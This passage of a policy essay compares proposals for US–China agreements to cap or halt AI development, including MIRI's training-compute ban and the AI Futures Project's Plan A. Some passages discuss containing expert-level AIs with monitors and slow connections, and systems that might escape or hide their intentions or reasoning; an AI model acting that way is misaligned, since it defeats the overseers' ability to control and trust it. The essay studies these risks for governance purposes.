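The rules differ in how they affect the gap between the leading country and the follower. If both countries adopted the nine-month wait, each would count the age of its own models. The leader would still have better old models to do its research, so complying would not by itself close the gap. Reserving 95 per cent of computing power has a similar effect, because 5 per cent of a large stock of chips is more than 5 per cent of a small one. A fixed cap on capability would let the follower catch up, because the leader would reach the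 cap first and have to wait there.

If Salib is right, Amodei is proposing the one kind of deal that China will refuse. Amodei wants to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and to coordinate with China while keeping the controls on chip exports. A threat to hold back Chinese AI can make refusing a deal less attractive, but the United States must also be willing to drop the threat in return for an agreement. A country that expects the same export controls whether or not it signs has little to gain by signing. Chinese officials had no sure way to tell whether the new chip restrictions before the Shenzhen meeting were something to bargain with or just another attempt to stay ahead.

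The American lead over China is also small, rarely more than six to 12 months according to Amodei. If the United States alone imposed a nine-month wait, it would lose most of its advantage in the models it uses for AI research, because they would be only about as good as China's newest ones. Lifland and colleagues answer that Chinese companies depend partly on American progress. These companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American algorithms, so slower progress in the United States would slow China as well. That is plausible while China is behind, but it becomes less true as the gap closes, and by then the United States would have more reason to abandon the rule.

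## Stopping now: the proposed ban on large training runs

The limits on automated AI research proposed in 2026 would mostly let capability keep rising, but more slowly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wants the rise to stop. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its plan calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a deal that the United States and China would lead. They deliberately set the point at which development must stop far below any level they consider dangerous.

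### What the draft would ban

The ban would prohibit using more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new model. A run of that size costs about a million dollars, and some models that anyone can download were trained with more, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would check that the run used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

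People could keep using models trained before the deal, however large. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and nobody can take back the ones people have already downloaded. Developers often improve a finished model by training it further, so the draft caps this extra training at 10^23 FLOP.

States would have 120 days to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this number partly because 16 chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models.

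The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. It exempts research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, and the body that runs the agreement could let safe projects of this kind exceed the training cap.

Scher and colleagues describe one way for states to reach a ban in stages. They would start with a joint declaration and begin tracking chips, then warn each other of large training runs, then test inspection methods. The full ban would come in the fourth stage. After that, researchers would work on safety for as long as necessary, perhaps decades, before anyone built superintelligence. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 would fit into the second stage.

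An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence. It advised against starting with smaller steps because its drafters doubted that the situation would become much clearer before it was too late. A gradual start is more realistic politically, but AI would keep advancing in the meantime. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about tenfold during a year of preparation.

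### Braking in fog

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and finding out afterwards may be too late. A developer can estimate how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, and inspectors can compare the estimate with the chips. With the same methods and data, more computing power also tends to produce a more capable model.

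Companies make some predictions using scaling laws, which relate the computing power used in training to a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why these laws are little help in choosing a cap. The error has no clear meaning outside the test, so somebody would have to work out what level of error corresponds to, say, the ability to automate AI research. Scaling laws also assume fixed methods and data, and both are improving quickly.

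*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk the draft's lead author gave before it came out, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver doesn't know where the edge is but knows it is getting closer, and so should brake. This is a good argument against trying to stop just before AI becomes dangerous. It doesn't settle how early to stop, because a driver who brakes too soon loses only a few minutes, while a world that stops AI too soon might lose a great deal.

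Another reason to stop early is that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments must control how people run it as well as what they train next. Scher and colleagues say this also applies to a model that can automate much of AI research, because it could find better methods, which a cap on computing power is meant to offset. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter.

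That judgement is now out of date, since AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration that METR measured. If states adopted the draft today, they would ban much AI research but leave people free to run models that can do a good deal of it. By the drafters' argument, the agreement would now need controls on running models too, and those would be more intrusive and harder to enforce.

### The status quo as a focal point

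A rule of "no large models after today" has much of the simplicity of "no gas". The present level of AI is a natural focal point because both sides are already there, and it won't change unless somebody acts. The longer everyone keeps to the rule, the more they are likely to expect it to last, as happened with the nuclear taboo.

The present level differs between the two sides, though. American companies would keep their existing models, which are better than China's, so China might see the deal as a way of keeping it behind. An American government might object that its companies could no longer extend their lead, and Scher and colleagues count the loss of that lead among the drawbacks.

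A freeze also gives developers a reason to hurry before it begins. AI companies could train larger models during the negotiations, just as the United States tested larger bombs before the 150-kiloton limit took effect. Companies also keep some models secret, so a rival couldn't easily tell an old secret model from a new one unless both governments registered their models on the day they signed.

The 10^24 threshold is well below the size of the best existing models, so it is not itself the status quo. MIRI says its main aim is to prevent superintelligence, and it hopes that the dangerous level is somewhat above today's best models. Since it doesn't know how far above, it recommends keeping new models below today's best as a precaution. It calls the number a best guess and admits that adopting it would be a gamble. The number is easy to remember because it is a power of ten, but that doesn't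 distinguish it from 10^23 or 10^25.

Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent, saying that numbers prevent disputes over the meaning of words. The example is awkward because there was a long dispute over whether Soviet tests exceeded it. Inspectors inside a data centre could measure a training run much more accurately than seismologists could measure a distant explosion, but they might still disagree about what to count. MIRI acknowledges that the rules for counting FLOP need more work.

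The line is also deliberately set below the level of real danger. A run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would probably produce a model no more dangerous than ones already free to download. A government that ignored such a breach would be right about the immediate risk, but it would then have trouble objecting to a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### A cap that loosens by itself

Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between them keeps changing because developers find better methods and data that let them reach the same capability with less computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in three years would reach the capability that takes 27 times as much computing power today (2.7 × 10^25 FLOP). In five years, it would reach the capability that takes 243 times as much today (2.4 × 10^26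 FLOP).

A developer could therefore match most of the Claude models released in 2026 within about four years of signing, and then surpass them, without breaking the cap. Those models took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train.

The threefold estimate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, and progress may have sped up since. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly fall at 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates, each about three- or fourfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the fall is several-fold and possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The table shows how each rate would affect the cap.

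| Yearly fall in computing power needed | What 10^24 FLOP buys after 3 years, in today's terms | After 5 years | Time until it buys what 10^26 buys today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.2 years |
| 4-fold | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 2.0 years |
| 16-fold | 4.1 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^30 | 1.7 years |

The lower rows are probably too pessimistic for a world that had stopped AI development. MIRI's estimate measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability others have already reached. They can do this partly by copying the leader's methods and training on its models' outputs. If nobody was moving ahead, they would soon have nothing new to copy.

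Even the threefold rate would undermine a ban meant to last for decades, so the draft restricts research as well as large training runs. To prevent a 10^24 FLOP training run from matching today's 10^26 FLOP runs for 20 years, the ban on research would have to slow the yearly improvement from 200 per cent to about 26 per cent. A single discovery could also undo years of that slowdown. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed about sevenfold.

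The parties could instead keep lowering the cap. At the threefold rate, it would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years and below 10^22, where monitoring now starts, after five. The largest permitted group of unmonitored chips would shrink from 16 chips to less than one after three years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't think governments should monitor them.

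Lowering the cap would also need the consent of both leading governments. The official in charge of the deal could lower it immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless both governments approved. Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as protection against pressure to loosen the rules. But as training methods improve, developers can build more capable models under the same cap, so a government that wanted such models could refuse to lower it. By contrast, a state could not loosen a ban on nuclear tests by refusing to amend it.

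A cap on training also does not cover improvements in how people use finished models. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that rules based on training could fail if developers got more capability by using more computing power each time a model answers a question. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), by MIRI research fellow Ruiloba Portilla, has since examined how this trend would affect the draft's three limits. Under the draft, technical staff would watch for new ways of prompting that make old models perform better, but that would only alert the parties to the problem.

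### Watching chips and watching researchers

Inspectors could check the limits on chips more easily than the ban on research. One H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them needs as much electricity as a city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000. Sites with fewer than 100 may be very difficult to find, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor groups as small as 16 chips. By the draft's estimate, smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records alone would not show where all the chips are.

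Research is harder to watch because a new method may need only a few people and ordinary computers. In his talk, Scher called the research ban one of the plan's weak points. The draft relies on interviews, informers and the small size of the field. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Informers would get asylum abroad, and some researchers might fear superintelligence enough to come forward.

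If one side suspected a secret site, it could ask for an inspection. Inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours of approval, compared with up to 24 days under the Iran deal. But the council that approves inspections decides by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would alarm the other side but wouldn't reveal what was at the site. The earlier version had a 15-state council that approved inspections by majority vote, which looks much safer.

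### The price of an early stop

A ban this early gives up more than a ban near the point where AI becomes dangerous. Countries would keep today's AI and could still develop narrow tools, but they would forgo the medical, scientific and economic gains that better general models might bring. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scheme, would stop development later, at about the level of top human experts.

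In his talk, Scher compared the plan with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion. These figures measure different things, but Scher roughly estimated that the AI industry is about 30 times as large as that market was, so it would have far more money to fight a ban.

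The pressure to leave could also grow over time. In the first years, a government gives up improvements that nobody has seen, but later it may know that a slightly larger model would probably help with a particular disease. If the ban works, there will be fewer frightening incidents to remind voters why they accepted it.

The invented numbers in the earlier example of a stopping line show how this could weaken a deal. Far from the edge, keeping the deal was worth 10 and a breakout had a 10 per cent chance of success. Near the edge, the figures were 15 and 60 per cent. The temptation a deal can withstand depends on its value divided by a breakout's chance of success. This ratio was 100 far from the edge and 25 near it. Suppose regret over lost benefits halves the value of the early deal to 5, while better methods double a breakout's chance of success to 20 per cent. The ratio then falls to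 25, which makes the early deal no more stable than the late one. An early line therefore starts with a large advantage, but the parties could lose all of it if they let the cap decay.

### How such a deal would end

A cap on computing power needs a rule for when to raise it, because computing power is only a proxy for danger. If a limit were set accurately at the point where AI becomes dangerous, no such rule would be needed, since the parties could already use everything that was safe. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) makes this point about capability limits in general, but thinks they are too hard to specify at present.

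Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when to end a ban. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set out criteria for its own end. They mostly specify how a state may leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Finke then graded several possible rules. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the date doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is a much better guide to the risk, but is harder for the parties to verify. Waiting for a period without AI accidents would give someone who wanted to prolong the ban a reason to cause an accident.

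Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw earlier with four months' notice, which is roughly how long it took to build a leading data centre in the fastest case so far.

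A fixed term makes the deal easier to sign, since no government has to promise restraint for decades. But the end date is itself a focal point, because all the parties would know the day on which their rivals might resume large training runs. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the deal to lapse could spend the time preparing. Under MIRI's draft, chip factories would keep running unless the council limited them, so by the fifth year there could be a large build-up of chips, along with any methods that researchers had found despite the ban.

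MIRI's draft agreement has no end date. MIRI suggests that the parties might lift the limits once researchers had been solving safety problems for years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and a single, closely watched project was ready to go ahead. The parties would review the agreement every three years. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment.

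The plans differ mainly in what happens if the parties disagree. A government that wants to resume development can wait for the term of Finke's plan to end and refuse to extend it, whereas under MIRI's it has to withdraw and give up its chips. Losing the chips would be a strong deterrent if anyone could enforce it, but the United States or China would probably keep its chips if it were determined to leave. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's data centres. A government might reasonably fear that its rival would use these switches in an unrelated dispute.

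A treaty of unlimited duration may still not last. The treaty limiting missile defences had no end date, and the United States left it in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

### States that would rather race

MIRI's main answer to doubts about incentives is that a state that understood the danger would not want to race. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes AI development as a race to suicide. It concedes that some state might take the gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of gaining great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but maintains that the real odds are nothing like that. By the break-even rule from the game model, a 5 per cent risk deters only a state that thinks losing control is at least 19 times as bad as winning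 is good. MIRI's answer therefore depends on persuading governments that the risk is far higher, or that extinction is far worse than any victory is good.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) imagines a deal in which either the United States or China is fairly sure superintelligence would be fatal, while the other only has enough doubt to hesitate. It compares this deal to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the Western powers' alliance with the Soviet Union against Germany. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its yearly output, so countries can accept huge costs when they are frightened enough. But people could see the German armies and didn't have to rely on a disputed forecast. The essay acknowledges that the threat from AI is less clear and expresses hope that it will become clearer.

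Other countries matter because a pause by the leaders alone would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without controlling anyone else, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. Under the draft, only members could own large groups of AI chips, and members would not normally sell chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so these restrictions would give countries a strong reason to join.

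A country that still tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions, then sabotage, and finally attacks on its data centres. Members would agree in advance not to treat a limited attack of this kind as aggression. MIRI cites the bombing of Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but those strikes also ended inspections of the sites they hit. Bombing a data centre could similarly leave other governments unsure where the surviving chips and researchers had gone.

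These threats would probably work best against small states. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. The threats would therefore do least to deter the two countries most able to break the deal. The deal would have to rely on each of them continuing to believe that building superintelligence would be a disaster for itself.

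## Stopping at the level of top human experts: Plan A and its critics

Unlike MIRI's draft, Plan A would let AI capability rise for several more years and stop it at about the last point where people could still contain the systems. It is the fullest proposal so far for a deal to stop near the danger edge. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a story that runs to 2040, with over a dozen supplements. *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

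### From shared chips to a shared ceiling

Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay on Schelling fences, also wrote parts of Plan A and describes its stages in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the first stage, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips. Few companies design these chips and few factories make them, so the two governments can order those companies to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. The governments find chips already in use by looking for giant data centres and following sales records. The planners estimate that this would locate 98.5 per cent of those chips, but nobody has tried such a search.

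Owners then move their chips to licensed data centres that the other country's inspectors can enter. Monitoring devices, which Alexander says would take a year or two to get ready, would show each side what the other's chips are doing. The planners want the deal to work even if each government expects the other to cheat as much as it can, so they add a threat, which Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. If one side broke the deal, the other would destroy its data centres. The planners call this mutually assured compute destruction.

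From the early 2030s, both countries raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same time and by the same amount. The existing companies keep training and selling models, which people everywhere can use. Most of the improvement comes from adding chips, because a large model built with familiar methods can keep reasoning in readable text, whereas newer methods might hide the reasoning. Companies must publish how they train their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo. Data centres that serve customers stay private.

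In the mid-2030s the two countries stop at top-expert-level AI. Because they don't assume these systems are trustworthy, they keep them in guarded buildings with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and they search people for memory sticks on the way out. AIs from other companies and countries watch each system and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops before building one.

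Vast numbers of top-expert-level AIs then work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Around 2040, people are confident enough to give aligned AIs the final say over dangers such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is for the sake of the story and that, by that point, it would be fine to wait until 2100. He allows about ten years for the alignment work, twice as long as the story does. According to the Kokotajlo interview, Plan A lets the pause go on indefinitely if alignment stays unsolved. Overall, Kokotajlo expects that people will not solve the problem in time.

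### How long a deal would last

Alexander gives several reasons for not going more slowly. Better chips and methods would eventually let someone train a dangerous system on a few scattered machines that inspectors could not find. Delay also leaves people exposed to pandemics and nuclear war, which safe and capable AI might help prevent. And the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips would give a cheater a route to superintelligence, though the planners think it would take more than ten years. A reply to readers of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* puts the chance that a secret project reaches top-expert level undetected before 2040 at around 10 per cent.

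His main reason is that deals collapse. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The Iran deal lasted barely two years. These durations differ so much that they are little help in predicting how long an AI deal would survive.

Lifland thinks there is roughly a 35 to 40 per cent chance that a deal would decline within five years, meaning that it would either end or become much less effective. He stresses that this estimate is very uncertain, and considers the two outcomes about equally likely. If the risk were the same every year, it would be 8 to 10 per cent annually. The table shows what that would mean for longer periods.

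| Years since the deal began | Chance it is still sound, if 35% fail in five years | Chance it is still sound, if 40% fail in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 74% |
| 5 | 65% | 60% |
| 10 | 42% | 36% |
| 30 | 8% | 5% |

The reply that estimated the risk of a secret project also put the chance of decline by 2040 at about 50 per cent. That is lower than the 58 to 64 per cent that a constant risk would produce over ten years. For both estimates to hold, a deal that survived its first five years would have to face only about a 17 to 23 per cent risk in the next five. The planners may expect the deal to become more stable over time, but two rough guesses could easily differ by this much for no reason.

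If the bottom row is right, a thirty-year halt is not a realistic goal. But the limit on using nuclear weapons has already lasted more than twice that long. A limit that survives its early years may become much less likely to break, though nobody knows whether this would be true of a limit on AI.

### Lifland's case against waiting lower down

The main alternative to Plan A within the scenario is Plan S, short for "Shut It All Down". Lifland's preferred version would halt the rise of AI capabilities for at least three to five years, then let it resume more slowly than under Plan A. He ranks Plan S below Plan A but well above the remaining options, which are to sabotage China's projects, use America's lead to work on safety, or race.

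Lifland argues that people could make better use of the time under Plan A. If the deal collapsed after three years, better AI would have spent those years doing useful work on alignment and helping governments make decisions, and researchers would have studied systems closer to those that could take over. Under Plan S, people would have had the same three years but much less help. Lifland therefore wants capability to rise for as long as people can be highly confident that it is safe.

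He also guesses that a deal would be more likely to decline under Plan S, because the better AI allowed under Plan A could produce tools that stabilise the deal, such as better ways to monitor chips. He isn't confident of this, since progress could also unsettle the deal. He grants that Plan S, as a simple halt, is harder to get wrong, and that under Plan A somebody is more likely to raise the ceiling too far and cause a catastrophe. If deals rarely declined, he would rate the two plans about equal, with Plan S possibly ahead.

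Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deal collapses after five years and a race to superintelligence follows. Under Plan S, people have spent those years working with today's AI and have cut the chance that the race ends in catastrophe to 40 per cent. Under Plan A, they have had better AI and have cut it to 30 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving the race is then 60 per cent under Plan S and 70 per cent under Plan A. Plan A is better overall if its own chance of causing a catastrophe during the five years is below about 14 per cent (1 − 0.60/0.70). If better AI cut the chance of a catastrophic race only to 38 per cent, Plan A's own risk would have to be below about 3 per cent.

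One critic thinks the help would be small because, in the critic's experience, the tasks that AI does well, or soon will, are not what holds alignment research back, especially the exceptional work that makes real progress. That may be true of the AI available while the ceiling is still rising, but it can't be true of top-expert-level AI as the planners define it, which would match the best alignment researchers too. People would still have to judge its work, though. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects people and AIs working together to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer may be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and he doubts that people would listen to it.

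Other objections concern what happens after the pause. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* finds it abhorrent to hand power to AI in barely more than a decade. Another critic thinks that even if Plan A prevented extinction, people would almost certainly lose control of their future permanently. Both could still accept Plan A's stopping line if the parties agreed to stay there much longer.

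### A simple rule and a moving one

Another critic prefers Plan S because its rule fits in one sentence: nobody trains a new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it is a good idea. Plan A needs regulators to keep deciding which improvements are safe, while chips accumulate and companies expect the capability ceiling to rise. Nobody has worked out how to write rules that reliably distinguish good safety arguments from bad ones. This critic thinks Plan A makes sense only if governments do better than expected, and cites human cloning as a technology that the world has managed to hold back.

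*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) quotes an episode from Plan A's own story that illustrates the problem. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with an AI that keeps learning on the job. Such an AI would be worth a great deal of money, but regulators test models before release, and this one could gain new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president telephones Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to ban it in both countries.

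The essay objects that this is not a procedure. Countries normally sign agreements to settle disputes without brute force, but here the next step after a failed telephone call is to destroy each other's data centres. The essay also argues that the plan lacks a tie-breaking rule because any rule that suited the United States would probably be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. One of the planners replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better idea. The planner thought that open research and a credible threat would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise the rest.

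Requiring both governments to agree before raising the ceiling would remove part of the difficulty, because a dangerous rise would then go ahead only if both made the same mistake. This would give Plan A some of the simplicity of Plan S, although a government that badly wanted a rise could still threaten to leave the agreement.

Plan S also becomes less simple when written out in full, as the many rules in MIRI's draft show. In Lifland's version, the halt ends after a few years, and regulators must then make the same fine judgments that Plan A requires, though they would have had longer to prepare and could go more slowly. Simplicity is therefore a real advantage of Plan S, but it may be temporary unless the halt lasts for decades.

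### Which fence?

The critic who doubted AI's help with alignment also denied that a deal gets stronger as capability approaches dangerous levels. "If anything," the critic wrote, it might get weaker, "since it goes past a natural Schelling fence." The critic didn't specify the fence, but the most likely candidate is a halt at today's level, because governments can agree to "no AI more capable than today's" without measuring how much more capability is safe. Once two governments have agreed to one increase, they have no equally obvious reason to refuse another until AI reaches the level of top experts.

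The level of top human experts may also be a focal point. It is one of the few points on the scale of intelligence that everybody recognises, and American and Chinese officials could both name it without prompting. It also fits the purpose of the deal, because a government can tell its voters that it uses every AI that people can contain and forbids the ones they can't. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would be harder to explain.

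But AI doesn't improve evenly. By the time a system matched the best experts in its weakest field, it might be far beyond them in hacking or persuasion, and safeguards would have to contain its strongest abilities. The planners chose this level because it is roughly the highest at which they expect safeguards and monitoring to work, not because it is easy to recognise. If these failed at a lower level, the parties would have to stop there. The actual limit is therefore the highest level at which control works, and two governments could place it quite differently.

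Top-expert-level AI is also past the line that many people proposed in 2026, because a system that matches the best people in nearly every field can do AI research as well as the people who built it. In the story, the international body that runs the deal decides that publicly released AIs should be bad at AI research. That turns a limit on what AI can do into a limit on what people may use it for, which inspectors would have to enforce every day.

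Alexander's Gandhi example partly supports Plan A, since Gandhi could safely take five pills once he had bound himself not to take a sixth. The parties to Plan A likewise name the stopping point before they start advancing towards it, and the threat to their data centres binds them to it. This works only if the other side would really carry out the threat. Forethought doubts that it would, because a country that punished a violation would lose its own data centres in return and, by the 2030s, much of its economy with them.

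### Whether people would still want to stop

The fence objection can be extended in three steps. Each agreed rise in the ceiling makes the next one look normal. Years without a disaster then weaken the belief that AI is dangerous. Finally, the parties must stop when AI is earning more than ever. All three steps are conjecture, because no two states have ever raised a shared ceiling on a dangerous capability, though there is some indirect evidence for each.

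The bombing of cities in 1940 and the companies' revised thresholds both suggest that small steps can erode a limit. Mowshowitz made a similar point about AI in reply to Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin suggested that people who disagree about AI should choose some alarming events in advance, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 per cent, and agree to take a pause more seriously if enough of them happen. Mowshowitz liked the idea but asked who would honour it, since people had already rushed past many things they once considered obvious red lines.

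Agreed steps differ from these cases because both governments would have to examine each rise, whereas in 1940 each side decided for itself that the next attack was a fair reply. Under Plan A the governments would sometimes refuse, as they do in the story about continual learning. A ceiling they had refused to raise several times might be stronger than one that nobody had tested. Whether refusing or agreeing became the habit would probably depend on how often they refused. If a deal raised the ceiling on schedule every year, everyone would come to expect the next rise.

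The second step already has a real example. Maxwell Tabarrok, one of the plan's critics, asked what anyone could have learned from a pause in 2023 that would have made Claude Mythos safe. He pointed out that alignment had improved alongside capability and expected this to continue. After five more years of rising capability without a catastrophe, many more people would find his argument convincing.

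In one sense they would be right to, because years of containing thousands of powerful systems would be good evidence that the guards could go on containing systems of that kind. It would tell us little about superintelligence, which the planners themselves say the same guards could not hold. But a politician who wanted to raise the ceiling could point to a long record of success, while those who wanted to keep it would have only a prediction to support their case.

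Safe years do not always weaken a limit, since long restraint strengthened the one on nuclear weapons. But people did not spend those years using slightly larger nuclear weapons without harm. Nobody took the absence of nuclear war as a sign that the bombs were harmless, and everybody could see pictures of Hiroshima. Plan S resembles the nuclear case more closely than Plan A does, because people would learn nothing during its quiet years about the stronger systems they had not built. Even under Plan S, people might forget why they had stopped.

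Running powerful AI could also make people more afraid of it. Under Plan A, researchers would deliberately create some misaligned systems in closed conditions to study their behavior, and the results would be public. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. Belief in the danger would grow if systems near the capability limit were caught trying to escape, but it would fade if they behaved well or hid their intentions. Hidden intentions would be the worst case, because the deal would weaken just when the danger was greatest.

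The third step depends on how rich AI makes people. In Plan A's story, every American receives a share of the proceeds, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, considers the growth forecasts too high and guesses that the economy would grow by 30 to 60 per cent a year. Even that would be many times faster than any large rich country grows now, and companies would have enormous sums to lobby with for the next rise.

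Supporters of Plan A argue, by contrast, that a country that is curing diseases and paying its citizens well has a lot to lose, so it should be less willing to gamble on superintelligence. The pause wouldn't take these benefits away, because companies could keep selling the AI they already had. Under Plan S, regret over lost benefits might build faster. This argument is reasonable for voters but weaker for a government that fears its rival, since wealth does not protect a country from a neighbour with superintelligence. In the earlier game model, benefits raise the value of keeping the deal, but a state close to superintelligence also has a better chance of breaking out.

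Belief in the danger therefore matters more than the benefits do. Prosperity gives people a reason to stay where they are only while they think that stronger AI could kill them. Once they stop thinking so, the benefits of the last few increases in capability become an argument for another. The claim that the line matches the reason for the deal has the same weakness, because it persuades only people who still accept that reason. Forethought makes a similar point about enforcement, arguing that the threat to destroy data centres works only while both governments are strongly convinced that a sudden jump to superintelligence would be unacceptably risky, and that presidents change and public support may wane.

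Plan S also depends on belief, but from the start, because voters have to accept a complete halt before AI has done anything close to the worst that people fear. Under Plan A, voters give up less at first, since AI keeps improving and they share in the gains, and the difficult decision comes some five years later. Plan A may therefore be easier to agree to but harder to carry through. If alignment took longer than the planners hope, the parties would have to renew that decision for years, with the most capable AI ever built already running in their data centres.

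The planners hope AI itself will help. Alexander describes AI forecasters good enough to show politicians and voters convincingly where each policy would lead. Such forecasters could keep people convinced of the danger after they had stopped feeling it. But governments would be asking AIs they don't fully trust whether to build stronger ones. The critic who prefers a simple rule adds that public reasoning can improve without better AI. Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, worked without language models, and this critic thinks the real shortage is of people willing to build such things.

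### Would either government sign?

Many readers of Plan A did not consider these questions because they don't expect superintelligence soon. Mowshowitz, who does, says that anyone who disagrees should oppose the plan openly, since its sacrifices would achieve nothing if superintelligence were not near. Others accept the danger but think the plan is politically unrealistic. One doubted that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in their country, particularly if Canada was chosen because the United States could easily attack the data centres there. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that an American government frightened enough to sign the agreement would take over the AI companies instead.

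China may see no need for a deal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and lists fields in which China is ahead, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. A confident, rising country might not believe that a rival's lead of a few months could ruin it. A planner conceded that this would undermine China's reason to sign, but said that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. In general, the country that is falling behind wants a deal more than the leader does. The leader needs another reason to sign, most obviously fear of losing control.

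Plan A does not ask China to accept permanent second place, which Salib and two critics quoted by Mowshowitz believe it would refuse to do. By Forethought's figures, China's share of the world's AI computing power would rise from 8 per cent before the deal to 20 per cent in 2040, while the American share would fall from 80 to 35 per cent. Shared research would also let Chinese companies catch up on methods. An American president would have to defend those numbers in an election, and if the deal later collapsed, the United States would face a much stronger rival than before. Forethought considers this a serious drawback, but thinks the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover probably outweighs it.

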